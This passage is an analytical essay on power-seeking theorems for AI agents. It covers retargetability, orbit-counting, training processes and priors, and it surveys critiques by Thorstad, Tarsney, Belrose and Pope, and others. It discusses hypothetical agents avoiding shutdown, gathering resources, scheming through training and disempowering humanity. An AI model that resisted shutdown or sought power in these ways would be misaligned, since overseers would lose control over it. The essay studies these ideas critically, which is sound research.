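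The same reasoning applies to the whole level. If the agent can hold a key together with any one of the other items, staying can win only when the key has a positive weight and the other three weights are negative. For example, suppose one item is worth 1 and the others −1, −2 and −3. The agent then wants exactly one item, which is the key in 6 of the 24 arrangements. The three-to-one ratio can be tight only in orbits with one positive weight and three negative ones, which the published derivation does not cover.

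With positive weights, the maximiser always leaves because it can get more of what it values outside. This is the ordinary argument for acquiring resources, and it has little to do with retargeting. Its conclusion is stronger than the three-to-one ratio because it applies to every arrangement of the weights. But it requires knowing that the weights are positive, whereas the counting argument was meant to work without that knowledge.

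### What a short list of features does in general

Permuting a few feature weights gives far fewer variants than permuting the utilities of individual screens. A thousand screens have 1,000! arrangements, but four weights have only 24, so no orbit has more than 24 members. This can greatly weaken the tendency. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with the player caught by a ghost or eating any one of 999 fruits. If every ending has its own utility, a maximiser survives in 999 out of 1,000 variants. If the reward has only two features, "caught by a ghost" and "ate a fruit", swapping their weights turns a preference for dying into a preference for surviving, so the split is one to one however many fruits there are.

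A feature list can also reverse a tendency towards death. In the earlier example with four ghosts and two fruits, dying had the advantage because each ghost had its own utility. If the designer gives one weight to being caught by any ghost, one to the cherry and one to the apple, two thirds of the variants favour survival. This result depends on the designer's decision to ignore the differences between the ghosts.

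Features usually record quantities, and these must match as well. Suppose the first room of Montezuma's Revenge held three keys, and an agent that left could finish with only one item. Rearranging the features can't turn three keys into one sword, so B contains no copy of the best inventory in A. With the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, three keys beat the best single item unless the key has the lowest weight. The agent therefore stays in 18 of the 24 arrangements and leaves in 6, the reverse of the original ratio. With the weights 100, 10, 1 and 0, it stays in 6 and leaves in 18, so neither staying nor leaving is more common in every orbit.

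Sometimes no feature corresponds to the smaller set. Suppose Pac-Man's reward has one weight for the cherry and one for the apple, but none for the ghost, so dying is worth 0 under every parameter. He survives if at least one weight is positive. If both are negative, he goes to the ghost, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. So when negative weights are admissible, the maximiser isn't retargetable from death to survival, and some orbits contain only variants in which he dies. When only positive weights are admissible, he always survives, and the retargetability condition holds vacuously.

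Reward functions for practical tasks often have this form. A designer might reward a delivery robot for each parcel and penalise it for the energy it uses, without giving shutdown any weight. Being off is then worth 0, and permuting the weights for parcels and energy can't raise that value. If the robot can gain more reward from deliveries than it loses through energy use, a maximiser has a reason to avoid an early shutdown. If every trip would reduce its total reward, the best plan is to switch off at once. We need to know the actual weights to predict which it will do, and counting their permutations doesn't help.

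## Retargeting a training process

The procedures discussed so far use their utilities when they choose, but a trained agent usually doesn't. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward function to adjust a policy during training, and the finished policy then runs without it. If a developer trains Pac-Man to collect cherries and then edits the reward function to give more reward for apples, Pac-Man still goes for the cherries. To redirect him, the developer has to retrain him with the new rewards.

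Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat the whole training process as the decision procedure and the reward function as its targeting parameter. The value f(A | θ) is now the probability that a policy trained on the reward function θ ends up in A. This probability accounts for randomness in which policy training produces and in the events that policy meets during play. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the trained policies, so a policy can seek power even if nobody can redirect it after training.

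### A criterion for training

In 2021 Turner stated a condition under which most reward functions train policies that end up in B, where B contains n copies of A. If the rewards of A are swapped with those of one copy in any reward function, training on the new function must lead to that copy at least as often as training on the old one led to A.

In Pac-Man, suppose 70% of the policies trained on the rewards (10, 5, 0) go to the ghost. Then at least 70% of those trained on (5, 10, 0) must go to the cherry, and at least 70% of those trained on (0, 5, 10) to the apple. If every game ends in one of these three ways, this is enough for the two-to-one ratio. If a reward function favours the ghost, more than half of the policies trained on it go there, so after swapping the ghost's reward with either fruit's, more than half go to that fruit. The two swaps therefore never give the same reward function.

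Because the condition requires only "at least", it allows training to be better at teaching Pac-Man to find fruit than to find ghosts. Turner also suspects that the condition is less sensitive to small irregularities in the environment than the theorems about optimal choice are. For example, a random trap in a corridor that no training run ever enters can't affect the policy.

We can test the condition by experiment. Turner gives the example of a simulated robot rewarded for running to the right. If we reverse the reward, the same training should produce a robot that runs to the left about as well. Such tests can cover only a sample of the possible reward functions, and Turner notes that sufficiently capable policies might hide how well they respond.

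### Five buttons

Turner and Tadepalli prove 4-fold retargetability for one small training process. The agent faces five buttons, such as the five first actions in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and each gives a fixed reward. A is {down} and B is the other four. The agent keeps an estimate of each button's reward and replaces it with the actual reward whenever it presses that button. On most trials it presses the button with the highest estimate. With probability ε it explores by pressing one of the other four at random. After T trials, the finished policy always presses the button with the highest estimate.

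On every trial, the agent presses the best button with probability at least ε/4. The chance that it never does so in T trials is therefore at most (1 − ε/4)^T, and a single press is enough to learn what the button pays. This gives their Lemma C.1:

probability of learning the best button ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

Proposition C.2 sets T to 100 and treats this probability as close to 1, without fixing ε. The proof requires the best button to be a more likely result than all the others combined. With 100 trials, the bound guarantees this only if ε is above about 0.028. If ε is 0.1, the bound is about 0.92. If ε is 0.01, the bound is about 0.22 and the proof fails, because it would need 277 trials.

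Whether the proposition is false for small ε depends on the starting estimates. Suppose the five buttons pay 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent starts with an estimate of 10 for down and 0 for the rest. It presses down at once, learns its true reward, and stays with it until exploration turns up something better. The table gives the probability that the finished policy presses down after 100 trials:

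| Reward for down | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.61 |
| 2 | less than 0.001 | 0.47 |
| 1 | less than 0.001 | 0.37 |

With ε at 0.1, 24 of the 120 arrangements of the rewards favour down and 96 favour the other buttons, the same split as for a maximiser. With ε at 0.01, 72 favour down and only 48 favour the others, so even the one-to-one tendency fails. Turner and Tadepalli allow any starting estimates, but their proof also relies on the symmetry between the buttons, which a higher starting estimate for one button breaks.

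If all five estimates start equal and the agent breaks ties at random, training treats the buttons alike, so permuting the rewards permutes the results in exactly the same way. The four-to-one ratio then holds for every ε and every T, but it can hold just because the agent learns poorly. With starting estimates of 0 and ε at 0.01, the agent presses a random button first and usually sticks with it. It learns the best button only 38% of the time, so in all 120 arrangements it is more likely to settle on one of the other four buttons than on the down button.

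### Outcomes that training rarely finds

Learning can also break the symmetry when some outcomes are much harder to find by chance than others. Turner's example is an agent with a trillion actions. Two lead to one outcome, and the rest are split evenly between two others. If the rare outcome is the apple and the common ones are the ghost and the cherry, an agent that tries 1,000 actions at random has about two chances in a billion of finding the apple. It would need roughly 350 billion tries for a 50% chance.

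Pac-Man, trained on the rewards 10, 5 and 0, therefore ends up with the better of the ghost and the cherry, which is the ghost in three of the six arrangements. Swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry still redirects him, but swapping those of the ghost and the apple may not. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 0 and the apple 5, the swap makes the apple worth 10 and the ghost 5, and he still goes to the ghost because he has never seen the apple. The training process is 1-fold retargetable, whereas a maximiser is 2-fold retargetable. If both fruits were as hard to find as the apple, he would go to the ghost and die in all six arrangements.

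Something close to this happened when DQN was trained on *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, learns by trial and error with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it scored 0 after training on 200 million frames of the game. Reaching the first key takes a long sequence of climbs and jumps past an enemy, and the game gives no points along the way.

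Turner and Tadepalli infer from such scores that DQN never collected the key, since the key earns points. Without it, DQN couldn't reach any of the other items. If a designer rewarded an agent for collecting items, DQN would receive zero reward in training whatever weights the designer chose, so it would always learn the same behaviour. DQN therefore isn't retargetable at all, whereas a perfect maximiser is 3-fold retargetable away from the first room.

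### Go-Explore

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) addresses the exploration problem with Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that keep an archive of the situations they have reached, return to a promising one, and explore from there. A situation can enter the archive even if reaching it earned no points. Once the search has found good sequences of actions, a second phase uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that also works when the game behaves slightly unpredictably.

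Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific knowledge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human. Its average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million, when its archive also recorded the room, position, level and keys. An earlier version, *Go-Explore* (2019), averaged 666,474 with such knowledge.

These scores come from the game's own reward, so they don't show that anyone could redirect Go-Explore by changing the weights of items. Turner and Tadepalli say only that it probably could be redirected. Another experiment by Ecoffet and colleagues gives better evidence. In it, a simulated robot arm has to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and earns a reward only for the specified shelf. Go-Explore learned the task for each of the four shelves and succeeded in 99%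 of trials. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames.

Let A be the first shelf and B the other three. Moving the reward from one shelf to another redirects Go-Explore almost perfectly, so Go-Explore is 3-fold retargetable from A to B over these four reward functions. The experiment tests retargetability alone, because no shelf gives the arm more power than another.

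Some recent agents can play a game through to the end. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), a language-model agent told only to "win the game" finishes the main quest of the game *Dogwood* in test runs that leave out the fighting. When told to avoid needless conflict, it reaches a diplomatic ending instead of a battle with the Goblin King. Here, changing the instruction redirects the agent without new training. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol cleared its one trial game of Pac-Man without dying, although the smaller GPT-6 Luna cleared at most 28% of its games.

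### Whether better algorithms are more retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli expect this pattern to be general, though they call this speculation. People value training algorithms that can teach many different tasks, and such algorithms respond to what their users reward. So the algorithms that impress us should tend to be retargetable.

The paper illustrates retargeting with a reward of 1 for the opening state of *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm teaches the agent to stay where it is. If the rewards for the opening state and the end of the game are swapped, a weak algorithm never finds the new reward, while a strong one trains an agent that plays the game to the end. Both algorithms can teach the agent to stay put because that takes no skill, but only the strong one can be redirected to teach something else.

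Greater skill would strengthen the tendency. Suppose again that Pac-Man's game can end with the ghost or any of 999 fruits, and that training teaches him to reach the ghost and k of the fruits. If he picks the best ending he can reach, he dies in one out of every k + 1 variants of the reward function. He always dies if he can reach no fruits, but he dies in half the variants if he can reach one, in a tenth if he can reach nine, and in one in a thousand if he can reach all 999.

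Turner makes a similar prediction about Minecraft, a game with a huge open map. Suppose an agent earns reward for finishing in a particular part of the map. A poorly trained agent will wander near its starting point, wherever the reward is. Most of the map is far away, so under most reward functions a well-trained agent should learn to tame a horse early and travel through the Nether, a region where moving one block is equivalent to moving eight blocks on ordinary ground.

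Turner and Tadepalli predict that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward functions. They suggest that the agents of 2022 were safe from incentives to seek power largely because those agents weren't skilled enough to act on them.

The step from skill to retargetability has two weak points. First, a score can rise because an algorithm has become more specialised. Go-Explore's best results on *Montezuma's Revenge* came from an archive designed around that game's rooms and keys, and that design would be no use for a different task. Second, new skills strengthen the tendency only when they make more outcomes in B reachable. If training taught Pac-Man to reach three more ghosts, and the reward function distinguished between them, a larger share of the variants would lead to his death. The speculation is most plausible for general-purpose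 training applied to tasks that all require the agent to keep operating.

### Default behaviour without a reward signal

Retargetability also depends on what an agent does without reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a trained policy tends to stay in the first room unless some reward leads it to leave. Permuting a reward function that is zero for every item leaves it unchanged, so the retargetability condition fails however good the algorithm is. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this by excluding the zero reward from the admissible set when they discuss trained agents.

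Excluding one reward function is enough only if the algorithm explores well. If an algorithm never finds the things a reward function rewards, that function has the same effect on training as a reward of zero. For DQN this was true of every reward on items, so we would have to exclude all of them.

An agent's default behaviour can also favour B. If an untrained Pac-Man agent happened to dodge ghosts, the zero reward would favour survival, so it wouldn't violate the condition. The result for a weakly trained agent may therefore reflect its starting behaviour more than its possible rewards.

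### Does finite training inherit the tendencies of its limit?

Many training methods approach an ideal procedure if they run for long enough. Value iteration, for example, starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly passes rewards back from each state to those that lead to it. In the limit, this yields an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under "rather mild conditions", a training process has the same tendencies as its limit after some finite time. The effect of a random starting point would then fade.

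The conjecture is false without a condition on ties. The earlier satisficer with a threshold of 3 favours survival in two of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 and ties in the other four. Suppose that after t steps of training, Pac-Man goes straight to the ghost with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like this satisficer. As t grows, he approaches the satisficer, which has the tendency to survive. But in each of the four tied arrangements, his chance of dying is 1/2 + 1/(2t), so for every t above 2, four arrangements favour death and two favour survival.

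If there are infinitely many reward functions, ruling out ties doesn't guarantee that a single stopping time works for every orbit. Suppose no two endings have the same utility, and Pac-Man maximises utility but adds a bonus of 1/t to the ghost at step t, left over from an early habit. For any particular reward function, the bonus eventually becomes too small to matter, and he chooses as a perfect maximiser would. But at any given step, some reward functions have utilities so close together that the bonus still decides the choice. After 1,000 steps, for example, the bonus is 0.001, so he goes to the ghost in all six arrangements of the utilities 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.

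The conjecture does hold for any one orbit that has no ties in the limit. The orbit has finitely many members, so after enough training each of them favours the same side as it does in the limit. The same is true of any finite list of such orbits, which may be all a developer needs. The training can still take a very long time, as with the apple that takes hundreds of billions of tries to find.

### Reward and learned goals

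Training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward or do whatever brings the most of it. Turner made this argument in 2022, and Turner and Tadepalli repeat the caveat in a footnote. In the common policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of finding and moving rubbish, but the robot won't necessarily try to seize the button.

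Turner has since granted that a language model may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that training could strengthen them. Other systems pursue reward more directly. A reader commenting on *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* pointed out that tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves for the best result, does maximise reward, and that AlphaGo-style programs combine it with learned habits.

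The counting theorem requires only that changing the rewards changes what the trained agents bring about. The agents don't need to have reward as their goal. But if reward isn't an agent's goal, we can't infer its behaviour in new situations from the reward function. This matters most for outcomes that never occur in training. Swapping the rewards of two such outcomes changes nothing the algorithm receives, so it can't redirect the trained policy from one to the other. If a robot never faced a choice about its own shutdown in training, a designer can't retarget that choice by changing the reward for shutdown.

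Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, permute the goal an agent might learn instead of the reward it trains on. They assume that the agent learns some reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that each such function is equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and can either shut down or carry on. Rewards for unvisited states make no difference to behaviour in training, so we can swap them and still have a goal the agent could have learned. If shutting down is optimal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal or tied under at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals, which is 90%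 for nine states. The proof also requires non-negative rewards, finitely many states and an agent that cares enough about the future. Turner objected that real networks don't pick at random among the goals that fit their training. A network trained to find cheese that was always near the top right of a maze went on to head for that corner and look for cheese there, which very few of the compatible reward functions would have led it to do. Krakovna replied that the result was meant to predict avoidance of shutdown and not the particular goal. That prediction still depends on the random draw, because a training process could reliably produce goals on which shutdown is acceptable even if most of the compatible goals favoured avoiding it.

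## From most parameter settings to predictions about one agent

To conclude from the retargetability theorem that one particular AI system will probably seek power, we need an argument like this:

1. The procedure behind the system's behaviour is n-fold retargetable from A to B.
2. So in every orbit, at least n parameters favour B for each one that favours A.
3. The system's actual parameter is about as likely to be any member of its orbit as any other.
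4. If the parameter favours B, the system will probably bring about an outcome in B.
5. Reaching the outcomes in B takes power.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that retargetability implies the n-to-one count. The last three statements are assumptions, and each can be false for a system the theorem covers.

### When a count becomes a probability

The theorem counts parameters but doesn't assign them probabilities. To get a probability, we need a prior distribution over the parameters the system might have. Suppose the prior stays the same when we permute the outcomes, so that the utilities (10, 5, 0) are exactly as likely as the other five arrangements. All members of an orbit are then equally likely, and at most 1/(n + 1) of them favour A. The system's parameter therefore favours A with probability at most 1/(n + 1), however the prior divides its weight between orbits. For the Pac-Man maximiser,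 the bound is one third.

Designers don't choose at random, though. Suppose they want Pac-Man to let the ghost eat him, and they give him the utilities (10, 5, 0) 90% of the time and each of the other five arrangements 2% of the time. A maximiser then dies 92% of the time, although four of the six arrangements favour survival. If the designers want him to get the cherries and choose (0, 10, 5) 90% of the time, he survives 96% of the time. The theorem holds in both cases, but counting arrangements is little help in predicting how often he survives.

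The count does set a minimum on how lopsided the prior must be to overturn it. If no member of an orbit is more than r times as likely as any other, the odds of B over A are at least n to r. This is because each of the n permutations turns the parameters that favour A into a separate set that favours B, and each of these sets is at least 1/r as likely as the original. In the example with the quiet ghost, n is 2 and r is 45, so the odds must be at least 2 to 45, and they are actually 8 to 92. With 999 fruits instead of two, the ghost could get most of the probability only if some arrangements were more than 999 times as likely as others.

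Turner similarly replies to the objection that designers choose carefully by arguing that they are more likely to make a mistake when there are more ways to make one. Whether this is right depends on how mistakes happen. Suppose the designers try to give the ghost the highest utility, succeed 90% of the time, and otherwise end up with a random arrangement of utilities. Pac-Man then survives 6.7% of the time with two fruits and 9.99% of the time with 999. More fruits can never raise this above 10%, because they affect only what happens after a mistake. Suppose instead that each fruit separately has a 0.1% chance of accidentally getting a higher utility than the ghost. Pac-Man then survives 0.2% of the time with two fruits and 63% of the time with 999. Turner's reply depends on mistakes of the second kind, where each extra outcome adds another chance of error.

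In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that a claim about most permutations has no consequences for a given agent's motives, because the agent acts on the utilities it has and its beliefs already include any uncertainty about them. The claim could matter for the agents that people might build, but only if designers could easily have ended up with a permuted version of the reward they wanted. Thorstad thinks this has to be argued for. If we assume nothing about the designers, we learn at most that they should use some judgement.

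In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad illustrates the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, at −100. Swapping the values gives a person who prefers robbery, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have become that person. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 added, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the values rank a crime highest, but that doesn't make Thorstad much more likely to commit one.

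The old lady example is convincing because we know how people usually get their values. A decent upbringing makes the kind arrangement far more likely than its permutations, so r is enormous. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need only a modest capacity for moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This argument is about training, and the 2021 and 2022 theorems can't rebut it because neither models how agents learn values. But the old lady example doesn't show that training resembles an upbringing.

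### The dispute over counting arguments

In 2024, critics attacked a related argument about AI risk for inferring probabilities from counts. Joe Carlsmith, who writes reports on AI risk, had examined this argument, which concerns "schemers", models that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. According to the argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" schemers that do well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

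Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. In the parody, we should expect training to produce a network that memorises its training data, because there are "more" of these than networks that generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while a memoriser can do anything on new inputs. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit those samples perfectly, and almost none of them get even half of the other problems right, but the trained network still generalised.

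Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of the good ones, so ordinary training avoided bad solutions even though many were nearby.

They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. A die lands on each face equally often because its makers designed it to, not because it has six faces.

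A prior that treats all permutations alike uses this principle, so the objection applies to the step from counts to probability. In the earlier Pac-Man game with 999 fruits, the probability likewise depends on how utilities are assigned. Under an even prior, a maximiser's chance of dying is one in a thousand if each fruit has its own utility, and one in two if all the fruits share one utility.

A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares this to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we know how the chord is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick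 the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Belrose and Pope also consider a defence of the principle of indifference from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply it only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI had one component that stored its goal and another that pursued whatever goal was stored, the goal would explain the behaviour, and we could count goals without counting behaviours. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces this design, because a component able to pursue any goal must keep information and skills that are useless for the current one, while a specialised network does better on its task with fewer resources.

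A maximiser that takes a utility function as its parameter has a slot for a goal, but the retargetability theorem doesn't require that slot to be inside the network. A training process can be retargetable through its reward function even if each network it produces is a collection of specialised habits. Belrose and Pope's doubt applies to counting the goals inside a network. It leaves open whether the developer's choice of reward has the effects the theorem describes.

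Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a looser version of the argument more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves real weight. He granted that this was "not especially principled". They replied that the same loose argument would have predicted memorisation, and that many researchers had expected it.

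A reader objected that this was hindsight. The reader argued that researchers had worked hard to find methods that avoid memorisation, that anyone without those methods would have been right to expect it, and that nobody has yet shown they have equivalent methods for scheming. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said his own arguments had counted either a network's possible parameter settings or the programs that could produce the behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of parameter settings well enough to do such a count.

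In the discussion under *counting arguments in ai safety*, a commenter argued that nearly any way of sampling very large networks would make friendly ones extremely rare, unless we built very specific information into the sampling. The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to do the same for "doesn't kill us". The author still thought counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train systems.

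That seems right for Turner and Tadepalli's count as well. Their count is closer to practice than a count of all functions, because developers choose reward functions and can get them wrong. It becomes evidence about a particular system only when we add information about which mistakes developers are likely to make.

### How much likelier

Suppose that the prior is perfectly even after all. The theorem still ignores ties and doesn't measure how strongly each parameter favours one side.

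We can work out what this leaves. Let A and B cover everything that can happen. Up to 1/(n + 1) of the parameters may lead to A for certain, and each of the others may lead to A with a probability just under 1/2. The overall probability of A can therefore come as close as we like to

1/(n + 1) + 1/2 × n/(n + 1) = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1))

This is 2/3 for n = 2 and about 0.5005 for n = 999. It is above 1/2 for every n, so the theorem alone never guarantees that B is more likely than A overall, even if B contains a million copies of A and the prior is even.

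Procedures that depend only on expected utility allow much better predictions, because their average probability of choosing A is at most 1/(n + 1) if A and its copies don't overlap. The same limit applies to any training process that meets Turner's criterion. For other procedures, predicting what will happen requires measuring how strongly the parameters favour each side.

### When "most" goes round in a circle

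A user of the LessWrong forum called paulom noticed a further problem when trying to use the relation to rank several options. The relation can go round in a circle. In paulom's example, three options get the values 1, 2 and 3 in a different order under each of three parameters. If we divide the values by 6, they become probabilities:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
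| Option X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Option Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Option Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

The three parameters form a single orbit. X is more likely than Y under parameters 2 and 3, Y is more likely than Z under 1 and 3, and Z is more likely than X under 1 and 2. Each comparison holds under two parameters and reverses under the third, so the three comparisons form a cycle. The procedure is 2-fold retargetable from Y to X, from Z to Y and from X to Z, so the theorem applies to every pair. Majority votes among three candidates can form the same kind of cycle.

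If most parameters favour staying on over shutting down, and most favour gathering resources over merely staying on, it doesn't follow that most favour gathering resources over shutting down. An argument that proceeds in steps therefore has to prove that last comparison separately.

The repair that paulom proposed is to add up the probabilities across the orbit instead of counting which is larger. B then beats A with strength n if, for every θ,

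sum of f(B | θ′) ≥ n × sum of f(A | θ′)

where both sums run over the members θ′ of the orbit of θ. Each option now has a single total per orbit, and totals can't form a circle. In the example, all three options total 1, so none beats another. Strengths also multiply along a chain: if Z beats Y with strength n and Y beats X with strength m, Z beats X with strength n × m. The definition that paulom first gave left out ties to match Turner and Tadepalli's. That version rules out circles but doesn't guarantee the multiplication.

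The summed relation requires the procedure to meet the stronger retargetability condition, which compares margins. But its totals are easier to interpret, because under an even prior over the orbit, an option's total divided by the orbit's size is its probability. The relation therefore compares the probabilities that a forecaster needs.

No repair is needed when f takes only the values 0 and 1, for instance when f records whether a set contains an optimal option. Each parameter that gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0 adds one to B's total and one to the count in B's favour, and ties affect neither comparison. Counting and summing give the same result, so paulom's objection doesn't apply to a maximiser that scores sets this way. A maximiser that breaks ties at random can score 1/2, so the summed version is needed for orbits with repeated utilities.

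The same author used the summed form in *Natural Abstraction*, a post about when agents with different goals would want to keep the same information about their surroundings. Requiring all utility functions to agree tells us very little, because one way of storing information beats another for every goal only if the second can be reconstructed from the first. A relation based on "most" is therefore attractive despite its defects. According to paulom, the summed form captures the preferences common to every prior that the chosen permutations leave unchanged.

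### Whether the larger set means power

If an agent will very probably bring about an outcome in B, whether it thereby seeks power depends on what B contains. Go-Explore's robot arm, for example, gains no power by reaching one shelf instead of another. Staying on is a stronger case of seeking power, since a machine that is off can do nothing more to pursue its goals. Money, computing power and access to other systems count as power if the agent needs them to reach many of the outcomes in B.

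Concluding that an agent will seek power over people requires further assumptions. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other topping someone suggested. Each can therefore guarantee any outcome, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. A delivery robot that needs to stay on has a reason to act against people only if somebody wants to switch it off, or if people control something it needs.

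Thorstad makes this objection to the 2022 theorem, among others. He thinks Turner and Tadepalli show at most that agents will try to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many kinds of agent would pursue something, such as power, to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad gives the example that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter to him too. Similarly, an agent that finds power useful may still refuse to do what getting it would require.

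Turner and colleagues suggested in 2021 that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that a bias towards keeping options open is real but that disempowering people may close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad also notes that Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that valued shutdown most could seek power by shutting itself down. The philosopher Adam Bales separates three ways AI might disempower people: holding illegitimate power over them, taking away their ability to build a good life, or removing their influence on the decisions that shape civilisation. The theorems don't show that any of the three is likely.

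This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the theorem as a proof of danger, because the definitions involve only two sets of outcomes and the theorem alone can't establish a conclusion about humanity. It is less damaging to someone who uses the theorem as one step of a longer argument and defends the other steps separately.

Thorstad's other specific complaint concerns trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that a highly capable agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different reward functions would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad rightly replies that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs a detailed argument of its own, though Turner and Tadepalli presented the idea as speculation. They proved retargetability for only one learning process, the one with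 five buttons.

Thorstad adds that the speculation is limited to reinforcement learning and doesn't cover agents that reason in more sophisticated ways about whether to shut down. This objection is weaker, since the theorem assumes nothing about reinforcement learning. It covers an agent that weighs reasons for and against shutdown if permuting what the agent cares about changes its choices in the required way. But the theorem doesn't show whether such an agent's concerns would ever take the permuted form.

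### What an even prior can predict

Tarsney instead asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change the distribution, every region of possible utility functions has a nonzero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The first condition is the even prior that turns counts into probabilities.

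Tarsney then compares pairs of options by the lotteries they make available, in four ways:

| The more powerful option offers | How the random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | more likely to choose it than not |
| an expansion of the other's lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose it |
| a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | at least as likely to choose it as not |
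| an expansion in every direction of a relabelled copy | more likely to choose it than not |

As an example of an expansion in every direction, suppose one option gives three endings with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A second option lets the agent pick any ending and give it a 60% probability, with 20% for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three endings does better with the second option. It would accept a small risk of a bad result to get that option, so the prediction also covers choices that carry some risk.

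The third row of the table is closest to the theorem, since it requires B to contain a copy of A and something extra. It gives the weakest result because, as in Tarsney's earlier example, the extra lotteries may not appeal to any additional agents. Tarsney doesn't claim how much more likely the larger option is, except when it is almost certain. Turner and Tadepalli's n gives a lower bound in some of the cases Tarsney leaves open. With an even prior and n copies that the permutations swap in the required way, the probability that the larger option is at least as good for a maximiser is at least n/(n + 1).

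Many pairs of options fit none of the four rows. One example is the earlier pair, which easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents rank differently. Tarsney uses that pair to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict choices under every prior that meets the three conditions. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so their options will often be unranked. To predict such a choice, we would need to know something about how the agent acquired its goals.

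The prediction gets better as the power on offer becomes nearly absolute, so that the agent could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, an option that lets the agent achieve any outcome with a probability of 99% is worth at least 0.99. An expected-utility maximiser would turn it down only for something worth at least as much. So if a superhuman system had a good chance of gaining such power, and trying had little downside, most goals would give it a reason to try. Tarsney thinks the convergence may have little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

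Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random draws, and leaves open whether developers can reliably train away the tendency to seek power. An aversion to power would change the prediction, although someone entirely ignorant of an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. Tarsney also points out that deciding whether to worry requires less precision, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough.

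### Turner's later view

Turner has become much more critical of this work than most of its readers, but before the 2022 paper he defended the study of optimal policies in an online exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complicated, so we can learn nothing about real agents from it. He also argued that agents pursue the goals they learn, and that the goals networks tend to learn may be very different from the reward functions people can write down. For example, networks might easily learn to follow rules and hardly ever learn to plan for results. Turner answered that it is reasonable to begin with a simplified model and then add the differences that matter, as a physicist might begin with a spherical cow.

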